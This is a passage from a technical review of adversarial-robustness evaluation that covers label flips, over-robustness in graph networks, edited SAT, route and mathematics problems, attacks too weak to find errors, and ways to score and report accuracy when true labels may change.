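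Nettack gives lower figures for the same networks because it often changes their predictions before the true class has changed. Over-robustness therefore depends on both the attack and the model, as recomputed-label accuracy does. Gosch and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order under strong attacks with or without the correction for label flips, but that the correction could change the ranking considerably under weak attacks.

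Gosch and colleagues don't publish a curve of recomputed-label accuracy against attack size, but the single-node example suggests its shape. Suppose a network changes its answer about that node only at the sixth new edge. The network is right with up to two new edges, wrong with three to five, and right again from six onwards. An evaluator who stops at four new edges, the node's original number of edges, sees accuracy fall but not recover. Gosch and colleagues also ran the weak attack with no limit on its size until each model changed its answer, and all the graph networks stayed wrong over long ranges of attack sizes.

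A model that ignores edges never recovers in this way. If a perceptron agrees with the true-label function on 65% of nodes at K = 1 and an attack flips nearly every true label, it then agrees on only about 35%, mostly the nodes it got wrong before. Its accuracy on the original labels is still 65%.

Suggala and colleagues proved that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, and Gosch and colleagues also extend this proof to graphs. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples, but a bad classifier can also have none. For example, a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has neither kind, because both definitions require a correct answer before the attack.

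Real graphs have no such formula. On Cora-ML, a citation network with seven classes, the median paper with a single edge kept its predicted class even after gaining more than ten edges to another class. In the synthetic graphs with K up to 3, a node's true class changed, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node had edges. Gosch and colleagues therefore suspect that the most robust predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust. The comparison makes this plausible, but they can't confirm it without an oracle for Cora-ML.

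### Logical formulas and shortest routes

An evaluator can also choose edits with a provable effect on the answer, then update the answer without running a solver on the edited problem. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* for two problems that are very slow to solve exactly when they are large.

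The first problem, satisfiability, asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause of a formula true. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "a or not b", and is true if at least one of them is. Geisler and colleagues allow these edits:

- If the formula has a known solution, the attacker may add or remove alternatives, provided every clause keeps at least one that is true in that solution. The same solution then still works.
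- If the formula has no solution, the attacker may remove alternatives without emptying any clause. This can only make the clauses harder to satisfy.
- If the formula has no solution, the attacker may also add clauses. Further conditions can't resolve a contradiction that is already there.

The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" has a known solution in which a and c are true and b is false. The attacker may change the first clause to "a or not c", because a is still true. The attacker may not remove a from the original clause, because that leaves only b, which is false in the known solution. But the resulting formula can still be solved with b true and a false. The rules exclude some edits that preserve the answer, so accuracy under these attacks is an upper bound on accuracy under all label-preserving edits.

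The restrictions are necessary because of how the formulas were made. The generator added random clauses until a formula had no solution, then kept both that formula and the version without the last clause. An attacker free to add or delete any clause could therefore flip every true label with one edit to each formula, and the original labels would be useless even at the smallest attack size.

Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a graph network that predicts whether a formula has a solution. They allowed changes to 5% of the alternatives or, for some formulas without a solution, 25% more clauses. Accuracy on formulas with 10 to 40 variables fell from 89.1% to 50.0%. Formulas with a solution were the most vulnerable. Random edits lowered accuracy on them from 79% to 74%, a single gradient step lowered it to 26%, and the full attack lowered it to below 20%. Changing 0.2% of the alternatives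 brought it below 50%.

These errors are harder to excuse than mistakes about a nearly invisible crossing. On a set of larger formulas without a solution, MiniSat, a conventional solver, took 0.135 milliseconds on average before the attack and 0.019 after the attack had removed alternatives, probably because contradictions are easier to find when clauses are shorter. The neural solver found these same problems harder after the attack. On formulas with a solution, MiniSat became somewhat slower, while another solver, Glucose, took about as long as before. Solving times varied widely, so the averages are only a rough guide to difficulty.

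The second problem, the travelling-salesman problem, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The attacker adds cities, so the best route has to change. For a new city Z and any two existing cities A and B, the detour is

length(A, Z) + length(Z, B) − length(A, B).

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the old best route, and the detour through Z is shorter between them than between any other two cities. Then the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. Consider any route that visits Z between a different pair of cities, R and S. Removing Z saves the R–S detour and leaves a route through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best route. The route with Z is therefore at least as long as the old best route plus the R–S detour, so inserting Z between P and Q gives a shorter one.

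For example, the best route through four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 has a length of 4. Suppose a new city is added inside the square, 0.1 from the middle of the bottom side. Visiting it between the two bottom corners adds about 0.02 to the distance between them. The next smallest detour, between diagonally opposite corners, adds about 0.13. The new best route therefore visits the new city between the bottom corners and has a length of about 4.02. The proof assumes that the old route was the best one. Geisler and colleagues took their starting routes from a conventional solver and describe them as near-optimal, so small errors in those routes could carry over to the new ones.

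Geisler and colleagues added up to five cities to each problem and tested two networks. One predicts whether a route of a given length exists, and the other, ConvTSP, outputs a route. For the first network, the target length was 2% above or below the best one, and they adjusted it after each attack so that the correct answer stayed the same. When a route of the target length existed, the attack made this network answer wrongly in most cases. Under attack, ConvTSP's routes were more than 2% longer than the best ones, about as poor as those that a simple insertion rule finds on unattacked problems.

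Label flips should not make accuracy fall and then rise in any of these tests. The correct answer never changes in the yes-or-no tasks, and the attack on ConvTSP compares the network's output with the updated route at every step, like the oracle-adversarial attack of Yang and colleagues.

Geisler and colleagues point out that other edits would change the answer. For instance, adding the clauses "x" and "not x" to any formula makes it contradictory. Such a plain contradiction might be easy for a network to recognise, so adversarial accuracy could well fall and then rise as an attack built up to one. Geisler and colleagues did not test such edits.

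Geisler and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT for ten more rounds, including some attacked formulas with correct labels. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 54.0% under attack and from 89.1% to 89.6% on unattacked formulas. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, the gains were 5.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. These gains are small, and the remaining errors under strong attacks may mean the network isn't expressive enough for the task.

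### Edited mathematics questions

A small edit to a mathematics question can change both the answer and the method needed to find it. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on such edits. The edits were not optimised against any model and have no numerical attack size, so the results show how models respond to label changes, but accuracy can't be plotted against attack size.

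Twelve doctoral students edited 279 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. They wrote two versions of each question, a simple one that the original solution method still solves and a hard one on which it fails. They changed as little of the text as possible, but both versions have a different answer from the original. A second person checked each new answer, and the team rechecked every question on which OpenAI's o1-mini gave a different answer.

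In one original question, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but now the person in the middle must present second. This is true in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the hard version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as if it only required consecutive seats.

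| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Errors on hard edits that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

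All 18 models in the study scored lower on the hard edits than on the originals, by 5 to 32 percentage points. Most scored only slightly lower on the simple edits. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

Scoring these edited questions against their original answers would be misleading. The accuracy of o1-mini on the hard questions would be 3% instead of 78.5%, and the nine questions counted as correct would be exactly those on which it wrongly repeated the original answer.

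A model can also reuse the old method and reach a new wrong answer, so counting repeated answers misses some of these errors. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and estimated that this kind of memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If they read 20 for each model, those percentages represent eight and five errors, too few to conclude that the models differ.

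Showing o1-mini the original question with its solution corrected 24 of its wrong answers to hard edits but made 24 right ones wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it corrected 57 answers and made 27 wrong, which raised the score from 38.7% to 49.5%. The worked solution supplies useful mathematics, but it also encourages the model to apply a method that no longer works.

The hard versions also need more difficult mathematics, so the drop in scores does not cleanly measure the tendency to reuse an old method. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) likewise describes them as more complex to solve. A model that never reused an old method would probably still do worse on them. Unlike the large attacks in the linear example, these edits change the answer and make the question harder, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to recover even if someone ranked the edits by size.

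## Rising accuracy curves caused by weak attacks

Adversarial accuracy can also rise with attack size when every true class stays the same, because the attack fails to find damaging perturbations within its limit. Scoring against the original label reveals this failure, since that score cannot rise under a perfect attacker, as shown earlier. If the score rises from 20% at one attack size to 30% at a larger one, the larger attack has missed a successful perturbation on at least 10% of the inputs.

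Four faults can produce a rising accuracy curve: loss gradients that vanish or mislead, steps that overshoot, scoring only the last step, and one-step attacks that leak the label into the image.

### Vanishing gradients on ballot papers

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that label bubbles on a ballot paper as marked or blank. For each model, they took 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly. They ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step length, at L∞ sizes from 4/255 to 255/255. They ran the attack with each of two losses: cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the difference between the model's raw scores for the two classes.

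| Accuracy by model and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 trained without borderline marks, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
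| Same network, score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy as the loss, accuracy on the first ResNet-20 rose from 16.8% to 30.4% between two perturbation sizes that the researchers judged invisible to people, so probably no bubble changed class. At 255/255 an attacker can turn a blank bubble into a marked one, but the scores appear to use the original labels, so label flips can't explain VGG-16's recovery to 45.3% either. With the score difference as the loss, accuracy did not rise for any of the six kinds of model in the study.

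The rise came from rounding in the attack's arithmetic. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores is p − y, where p holds the model's two probabilities and y is (1, 0) for a marked bubble. For one borderline mark, ResNet-20 gave a score of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank", so the probability of "blank" was about e^−97.8, or 3 × 10^−43. In 32-bit arithmetic, this number became 0 and the other probability became exactly 1, so p − y was (0, 0). The chain rule then gives a gradient of zero for every pixel, and PGD does not move. A similar mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a tiny but nonzero gradient, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

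The score difference avoids the problem because its gradient with respect to the raw scores is always −1 for the true class and +1 for the other, however confident the model is. Mahmood and colleagues adapted it from a published loss, the difference of logits ratio, by removing the divisor, which is defined only for three or more classes.

Zero gradients at the start of the attack explain only part of the ResNet-20 curve. In a separate test with PGD at about 8/255, 179 of 1,000 bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, close to the 16.8% that survived the smallest APGD attack. Accuracy rose to 64.7% under larger attacks, so these must also have failed on many bubbles with a nonzero first gradient. Longer steps may have moved these bubbles into regions where the network was even more confident of the original answer, but the study does not test this. Starting from random points does not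 reliably prevent zero gradients, because gradients can also vanish after the first step.

A failed attack does not always produce a rising curve. The ResNet-20 trained without borderline marks stayed at 100% accuracy at every attack size under the cross-entropy attack, even though a perturbation of 255/255 can turn a blank bubble into any other image.

Even when gradients exist, they can point in an unhelpful direction. When the researchers printed attacked blank bubbles and scanned them, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 96.2% at 16/255 to 99.6% at 32/255, even though the attack used the score difference. The attack followed the gradient of the classifier alone, but the bubbles also passed through a printer, a scanner and a denoising network.

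In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attack a defence that sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero. A small change to the input can change which activations remain, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. They estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of each input and used it in an attack that reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

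### Overshooting and last-step scoring

An attack can fail even when every gradient is correct. Suppose an input lies at 0 on a line, and the true class is the same everywhere on the line. The model is wrong only between 0.20 and 0.30, and the loss is highest at 0.25. The attack takes four steps of length ε/4, each towards higher loss.

| ε | Points visited | Model at the last point | Model wrong at any point? |
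|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24 | Wrong | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.22, 0.44 | Right | Yes |
| 1.60 | 0.40, 0, 0.40, 0 | Right | No |

At ε = 0.88, the attack reaches the error twice but ends at a point the model classifies correctly. An evaluator who checks only the last step will therefore miss an error that checking every step would catch. At ε = 1.60, the attack jumps over the error each time, so only shorter steps will reach it.

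One-step attacks are especially likely to overshoot, because the step grows with ε. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ordinarily trained ImageNet network with a single step towards the class it had given the lowest probability. Accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8/255 but 29.5% at 16/255, a difference too large to be chance with 50,000 test images. They give no cause, but overshooting fits their other results. When they split the same attack into steps of 1/255, accuracy on an ordinarily trained network fell to 1.8% at 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255.

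Standard software can introduce last-step scoring into an evaluation. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search, even if only an earlier point had fooled the model. They recommend keeping the best point instead. They also treat an attack as unfinished if its best loss improved during the last ten steps by at least 1% of the total range. This test identifies searches that are too short, such as those in two earlier evaluations that ran PGD for 7 and 10 steps.

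The low-rank study cited earlier measured the effect of last-step scoring on a real network. Sanyal, Kanade and Torr (2018), in *Low Rank Structure of Learned Representations*, an earlier title of that study, kept ε at 0.1 and varied the number of steps, each of length 0.01. They compared two measures after k steps:

- Instantaneous accuracy is the share of images whose predicted class after step k is the same as before the attack.
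- Cumulative accuracy is the share whose predicted class has stayed the same at every step up to k.

Instantaneous accuracy rose at some steps, although cumulative accuracy cannot rise. Neither measure uses a true label, so label flips cannot have caused the rise. The study varied the number of steps rather than the attack size, so it is indirect evidence about curves plotted against ε.

### Attacks that leak the label

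Kurakin and colleagues also trained networks on one-step attacks and found that one of these networks was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Each row of the table gives results for a network trained and tested with the same kind of attack.

| Attack used for training and testing | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
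| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The fast gradient sign method computes its perturbation from the true label, so the added pattern can contain information about that label. For example, if the attack always added faint stripes to dog images and faint dots to cat images, a network trained on the results could learn to classify any image with stripes as a dog. The researchers call this label leaking. A larger ε makes the pattern stronger, which could explain why accuracy rose as ε increased to 8/255.

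To detect label leaking, they make two attacked versions of an image, one using the true label and one without it. The label has leaked if the network classifies only the first version correctly. Leaking doesn't always push accuracy above the accuracy on clean images. With an MNIST network from earlier work, 79 labels leaked among 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, but nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that.

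The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps, probably because the resulting patterns were less predictable. It also disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. The simplest fix is to compute the perturbation from the class the network predicts.

However, removing the leak doesn't make a one-step attack strong. A network trained on single steps towards the least likely class scored 74.5% against that attack at 8/255, but a network trained in the same way scored 3.0% against the many-step version. Accuracy also rises slightly in the table's second row, from 72.8% to 73.4%, so a one-step curve can go up even when the attack doesn't use the true label.

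### The unlimited-attack check

If ε is large enough for the ball to contain every possible input, the ball includes an input that the model assigns to a different class, unless the model always gives the same answer. A working attack should therefore reduce original-label accuracy to zero. Pintor and colleagues run an unlimited attack on a small sample of inputs and treat any failure as evidence that the search is stuck. The attack on VGG-16 fails this check because it leaves accuracy at 45.3% when ε is 255/255.

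Accuracy at a smaller attack size can also reveal a weak attack. At an L∞ size of 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes, original-label accuracy under a perfect attack can't exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues cite a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this size as a clear case of gradient masking, in which the attack cannot obtain useful gradients. They removed the operations that made the defence's gradients unreliable, tried several target classes, and reduced accuracy to 5% at a size of only 0.031.

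The check assumes that the attacker can reach any input. It does not apply to attacks that must preserve the true class, such as the restricted edits to logical formulas, because a good model may stay accurate under such attacks at every size.

It does not apply to recomputed-label accuracy either. An unlimited attack can push an input deep into another class, where the model correctly predicts the new label, as the full step did with the two linear classifiers. The evaluator should therefore run the unlimited attack but score the model's predictions against the original labels.

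The check is different for an attack that searches for disagreements between the model and the true-label function. Once the ball covers every input, it contains every input the model misclassifies. So if the model misclassifies even one unattacked test input, a successful search must reduce accuracy to zero.

### Telling weak attacks from label flips

An evaluator who sees recomputed-label accuracy rise can look for the cause in four steps:

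1. **Rescore the same attacked inputs with the original label.** If this score rises, the attack is weak at the larger size. If it does not, the rise in recomputed-label accuracy comes from inputs whose true class changed, because the two scores agree on all the others.
2. **Reuse successful smaller perturbations.** Wherever the larger attack leaves the model's answer at the original label but a smaller one changed it, substitute the smaller perturbation. Original-label accuracy then cannot rise. Compute the true labels again for the new set. Any rise that remains comes from label flips.
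3. **Change the loss and restart.** Try the score difference, several random starting points, and more but shorter steps, and keep the best point from each search. If original-label accuracy falls, the previous attack was too weak.
4. **Count label flips.** At each attack size, record how many inputs have changed class and how often the model gives the new class. Without label flips, the two scores are identical, so only a weak attack can explain a rise.

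In the second step, the evaluator must count a perturbation as successful when the model's answer differs from the original label. If the evaluator instead reuses points where the model disagrees with the recomputed label, accuracy can't rise, whichever of the two causes produced the original rise. For image A in the four-pixel example, the evaluator would then reuse the damaging perturbation from ε = 0.10 at ε = 0.30, in place of the one that flips the label. The rise would disappear even though the original attack was not weak.

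Changing one part of the attack at a time helps to identify the fault.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gradient is exactly zero, or original-label accuracy falls with the score-difference loss | Vanishing gradients |
| Original-label accuracy falls with averaged gradients or a search that uses no gradients | Misleading gradients |
| Original-label accuracy falls with shorter steps | Overshooting |
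| Original-label accuracy falls when the evaluator checks every step | Last-step scoring |
| Original-label accuracy falls when a one-step attack uses the predicted label | Label leaking |
| Original-label accuracy does not rise, but recomputed-label accuracy rises as more labels flip | Label flips |

Label leaking and label flips can both raise accuracy on recomputed labels above the clean figure, so such a rise is not enough to identify leaking. Accuracy on the original labels distinguishes the two because it rises with leaking but not with label flips alone.

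Both causes can occur together. In the following invented example, the model always gives the new class when an image's true class changes.

| Out of 100 attacked images | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.30 after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class unchanged, model right | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| Class unchanged, model wrong | 40 | 14 | 22 |
| Class changed, model right | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| Original-label accuracy | 50% | 58% | 50% |
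| Recomputed-label accuracy | 60% | 86% | 78% |

Original-label accuracy rises by eight points, so the larger attack must have failed on at least eight images where the smaller one succeeded. Suppose it failed on exactly eight, and the smaller perturbations left the true class of those images unchanged. Using the smaller perturbations for them lowers recomputed-label accuracy at ε = 0.30 from 86% to 78%. So 8 points of the 26-point rise in recomputed-label accuracy come from the weak attack, and the other 18 come from label flips.

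Substitution recovers only errors that a smaller attack has already found. A stronger search may find others, and Pintor and colleagues warn that a more powerful attack may exist even when an attack passes all their checks. A stronger search will lower original-label accuracy, but it may make recomputed-label accuracy rise more steeply, because it can also push more inputs across the true boundary.

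## How to score and report an evaluation when labels may change

An evaluator who uses a strong attack must still decide where to get the new labels and what to do with inputs whose true class has changed. These choices differ across the studies that deal with changing labels.

| Study | Source of the new label | Cost and error | What the attacker changes | Inputs whose class changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
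| Vilucchio and colleagues | True weights of a linear classifier | Almost free, exact | Inputs or latent variables | Forbidden |
| Stevinson and colleagues | Largest of several sums | Almost free, exact | Input numbers | Kept, but not counted as successful attacks |
| Kindermans and Staats | Program that looks for crossings | Computer time, exact for the path drawn | Latent variables | Kept with the new label |
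| Geisler and colleagues, formulas | Proof that the answer survives the edit | Almost free, exact | Clauses | Forbidden |
| Geisler and colleagues, routes | Proof that gives the new best route | Almost free, exact if the old route was the best | Cities | Kept with the new route |
| Gosch and colleagues | Bayes-optimal classifier | Cheap, recovers the assigned class of 91.7% of nodes at K = 1 | Edges | Forbidden in one score, counted in another |
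| Yang and colleagues | Second network | One run of the network, unknown disagreement with people | Pixels | Kept with the teacher's label |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Forty people | Expensive, no agreement on 12 to 18 digits in 100 | Pixels | Kept, and classifiers tested only on these |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Three people and GPT-4 | Four labels for each of 2,629 images | Pixels | Removed, as a proposal for the benchmark |
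| Huang and colleagues | Doctoral students, with a second check | Twelve students for 279 questions | Wording | Kept, since every edit changes the answer |

Even labels from a program can be slow to produce. Kindermans and Staats found that labelling curves during training took most of the training time, so they generated their datasets beforehand. Replacing a smooth curve with straight segments can also add or remove a crossing, which they accept because the image depends on the same 100 points. Human labels cost much more. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives this cost as the main reason for testing every classifier on one set of altered digits instead of attacking each classifier separately.

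Of these studies, only the one on curves reports accuracy that falls and then rises with attack size.

### Which score answers which question

Label-preserving accuracy measures how often a model correctly classifies perturbed inputs whose true labels have not changed. A carmaker would need it to find out whether a camera misreads altered road signs that drivers still read correctly.

Worst-case agreement measures whether the model is right everywhere near an input, including at points that belong to another class. It suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow program with a network and needs the two to agree throughout a region.

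Recomputed-label accuracy measures a model's behaviour only on the inputs that one attack produces. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a definition of adversarial examples that supports this measure. It covers any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the attack succeeds. If only successful attacks counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%. The definition also judges mistakes against an absolute standard of correct behaviour, so an attacked input can be scored by its current class.

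None of these scores is enough on its own to rank models. For the two linear classifiers at ε = 1, the model's label-preserving accuracy is 40.1%. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets 50%, because it is right on every positive input and no perturbation changes its answer. But that classifier's worst-case agreement is 15.9%, compared with 25.6% for the model.

Gosch and colleagues address this problem with a weighted sum of two losses, one for adversarial examples and one for over-robustness. The evaluator chooses the weights and considers the sum alongside the ordinary error rate. Reporting the two losses separately is more informative, because the weights reflect a judgement about which mistake is worse.

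### Excluding label flips during or after the search

An evaluator can prevent label flips by checking the true class at every step and rejecting any step that changes it. For image A at ε = 0.30, the attacker can then lower the right-hand pixels by just under 0.20. The image is still bright, but the model outputs "dark", so the restricted attack finds an error that the full attack missed.

With the 98,304 test curves, nine attack sizes and 100 steps per attack, checking the label at every step takes about 88 million checks, which is more than people could do by hand. Checking only the final points takes fewer than 900,000.

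The restricted search can also get stuck, because the inputs that keep their class may not form one connected region. For example, an attack might have to remove one crossing from a curve and create another before it reaches an image that the network misclassifies. If it rejects the first change, it never reaches that image, and the reported accuracy is too high. It is safer to let the attack cross the class boundary but count an error only at points where the original class still holds.

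Discarding inputs whose true label changed under the attack requires only one label per input, but it can miss a valid attack at a smaller size, such as the one at ε = 0.10 on image A.

Keeping every attacked input in the denominator shows how much the evaluation leaves unknown. Suppose 700 of 1,000 attacked inputs keep their class and the model is right on 600 of these. Discarding the other 300 gives an accuracy of 600/700, or 85.7%. With all 1,000 inputs in the denominator, label-preserving accuracy is between 60% and 90%, provided the attack missed no label-preserving perturbation that fools the model on any of the 600. If smaller perturbations fool the model on 120 of the other 300 without changing their class, the upper limit falls to 78%.

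### A separate budget for each input

Giving each input its own attack size can also avoid label flips. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) use four points in a plane in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* to show why a single size may not suit a whole dataset. Two of the points, (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1), belong to different classes and are 0.2 apart. The other two, (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), also belong to different classes but are 1.1 apart.

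With an attack size above 0.1, the balls around the two left-hand points overlap, so no classifier can keep the original labels throughout both balls. But a size of 0.1 is a very weak test for the right-hand points. A horizontal boundary at height 1 passes at all four points, even though it is only 0.1 above the lower right-hand point and could be much further away.

Chowdhury and Urner instead give each point a radius of c times its distance to the nearest data point of another class. With c = 1/2, the radius is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. The horizontal boundary now fails the test at the lower right-hand point, while a boundary at height 1 on the left and 1.45 on the right passes it at all four points.

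Balls from different classes can't overlap if c is at most 1/2. Suppose two points x and x′ of different classes are a distance D apart. The ball around each has a radius of at most cD, because the nearest point of another class is at most D away. The two radii therefore add up to at most 2cD, which is at most D.

Chowdhury and Urner prove that, for some distributions, using a single perturbation size that is even slightly too large makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of the inputs. Their ideal test instead sets a size for each sample, using the largest ball around it on which the Bayes-optimal classifier gives a constant answer. Since this classifier is usually unknown, they use distances between data points as a substitute.

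The substitute can allow perturbations that are far too large. With c = 1/2, the distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* would give every MNIST test digit an L∞ budget of at least 0.406. But in the 2020 digit study, hand-made changes within 0.4 flipped the labels of 88% of digits, and changes within 0.3 flipped 26%.

It is better to measure the distance to the true boundary directly. The definition in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* doesn't count an unrecognisable image as another class, so a budget below this distance can still produce images that nobody can label. Kindermans and Staats's search can only overestimate the distance, so an evaluator using it should set the budget well below the estimate.

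Suppose the true distance is known, and the attacker of the earlier linear model may use a fraction c of it. The true class can't change while c is below 1. Original-label accuracy is then

1/2 + arctan((m − c)/s)/π.

With m = 0.95, accuracy falls from 89.9% at c = 0 to 80.7% at c = 0.5, and approaches 44.9% as c approaches 1. This score cannot rise as c grows, but it barely tests the model on hard inputs because inputs near the boundary get almost no perturbation budget.

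### Limiting the attack to a Voronoi cell

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, keep one attack size but restrict each attack to the part of the ball around a data point that lies inside that point's Voronoi cell. The cell consists of every location closer to that point than to any other data point.

The example includes a point of class A at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1). At ε = 1.0, the L2 ball of radius ε around each point contains the other point. To keep the original label throughout the ball around (1, 1), a classifier would have to label (2, 1) as A, even though that point belongs to class B.

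The line x₁ = 1.5 separates the cells of these two points, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate. Starting from (1, 1) with ε = 1.0, an attacker may move to (1.4, 1.6), which is 0.72 from the starting point and 0.85 from the class B point. The attacker may not move to (1.6, 1.6), which is inside the ball but closer to the class B point than to the starting point.

Three simple classifiers show how this changes the score on the two points.

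| Classifier | No attack | Original-label accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Original-label accuracy, ε = 1.0 | Voronoi score, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to the left of 1.5, B to the right | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A to the left of 1.3, B to the right | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 1.0, the classifier that always answers A has the highest original-label accuracy. The Voronoi score is instead highest for the boundary halfway between the points. The boundary at 1.3 fails because an attacker can move (1, 1) across it to (1.4, 1) without leaving the original point's Voronoi cell.

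Under a perfect attack, the Voronoi score can't rise with ε, for the same reason that O\* can't. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, every ball fits inside its cell, and the Voronoi score equals O\*. Kim and colleagues simplify the calculation by ignoring data points more than 2ε away from x. These points can't restrict an attack of size ε, because every location in the ball around x is closer to x than to any of them.

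A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each location the class of the closest data point. Inside the cell of x, that point is x, so the classifier gives the label of x and scores 100% at every ε. Kim and colleagues also prove conversely that, with no limit on ε, any classifier that scores 100% must match the nearest-neighbour classifier except possibly on the boundaries between cells. The Voronoi score thus measures agreement with nearest-neighbour classification, and that classifier scores 100% on the training data even if it performs badly on new inputs.

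So the Voronoi method uses a true-label function, although it needs no reference model. That function also depends on the sample, so adding a class A point at (1.2, 1) moves the assumed boundary from 1.5 to 1.6 even though the true classes haven't changed. For images, the main difficulty is pixel distance. The MNIST test digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.4 are still closer to the original digit than to any training digit of another class, so the Voronoi score would reward a classifier for keeping the old label.

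### Errors in the new labels

A labeller's mistake can turn a correct answer into an apparent error, or an error into an apparently correct answer. Suppose there are two classes, and the labeller is wrong on a share η of inputs, independently of the model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy p agrees with the labeller when both are right or both are wrong. Measured accuracy q is therefore

q = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η,

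which gives

p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η).

If measured accuracy is 90% and η is 5%, true accuracy is 0.85/0.90, or 94.4%. The correction depends strongly on η, as the same measurement gives a true accuracy of 92.6% if η is 3% and 96.5% if it is 7%. A perfect model would have a measured accuracy of 95% when η is 5%, so a much higher figure would suggest that the estimate of η is wrong or that the mistakes aren't independent.

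With K classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the formula becomes

p = (q − η/(K − 1)) / (1 − η − η/(K − 1)).

With ten classes and the same measurements, true accuracy is 94.7%. But people's mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the classes. For example, they confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0.

The evaluator needs a separate estimate of the label error rate η at each attack size, because inputs near the true boundary are harder to label. Suppose η is 2% without an attack, 15% at a medium size and 3% at a large size. A perfect model would then have measured accuracies of 98%, 85% and 97%, so label error alone would make its measured accuracy fall and then rise.

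Labelling the same inputs twice gives an estimate of η. For two classes, independent labellers with the same error rate disagree on a fraction 2η(1 − η) of inputs, so disagreement on 9.5% implies that η is 5%. The estimate misses mistakes that both labellers make, such as when a crossing is too small for either to see.

Even a low labelling error rate can distort the accuracy measured on flipped inputs. Suppose an attack changes the true class of 20 inputs out of 1,000, and the labeller's error rate η is 5%. The labeller finds 19 of the 20 changes but also reports a change for 49 of the other 980 inputs. A perfect model matches the reported new class on only 19 of these 68 inputs, so its measured accuracy on them is about 28%. The evaluator should have each apparent flip labelled again before publishing that figure.

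### When the attack also fools the labeller

If the model and labeller tend to make the same mistakes, the correction for label error can be badly wrong. For two classes, measured accuracy is

q = 1 − (model's error rate) − (labeller's error rate) + 2 · (share on which both are wrong).

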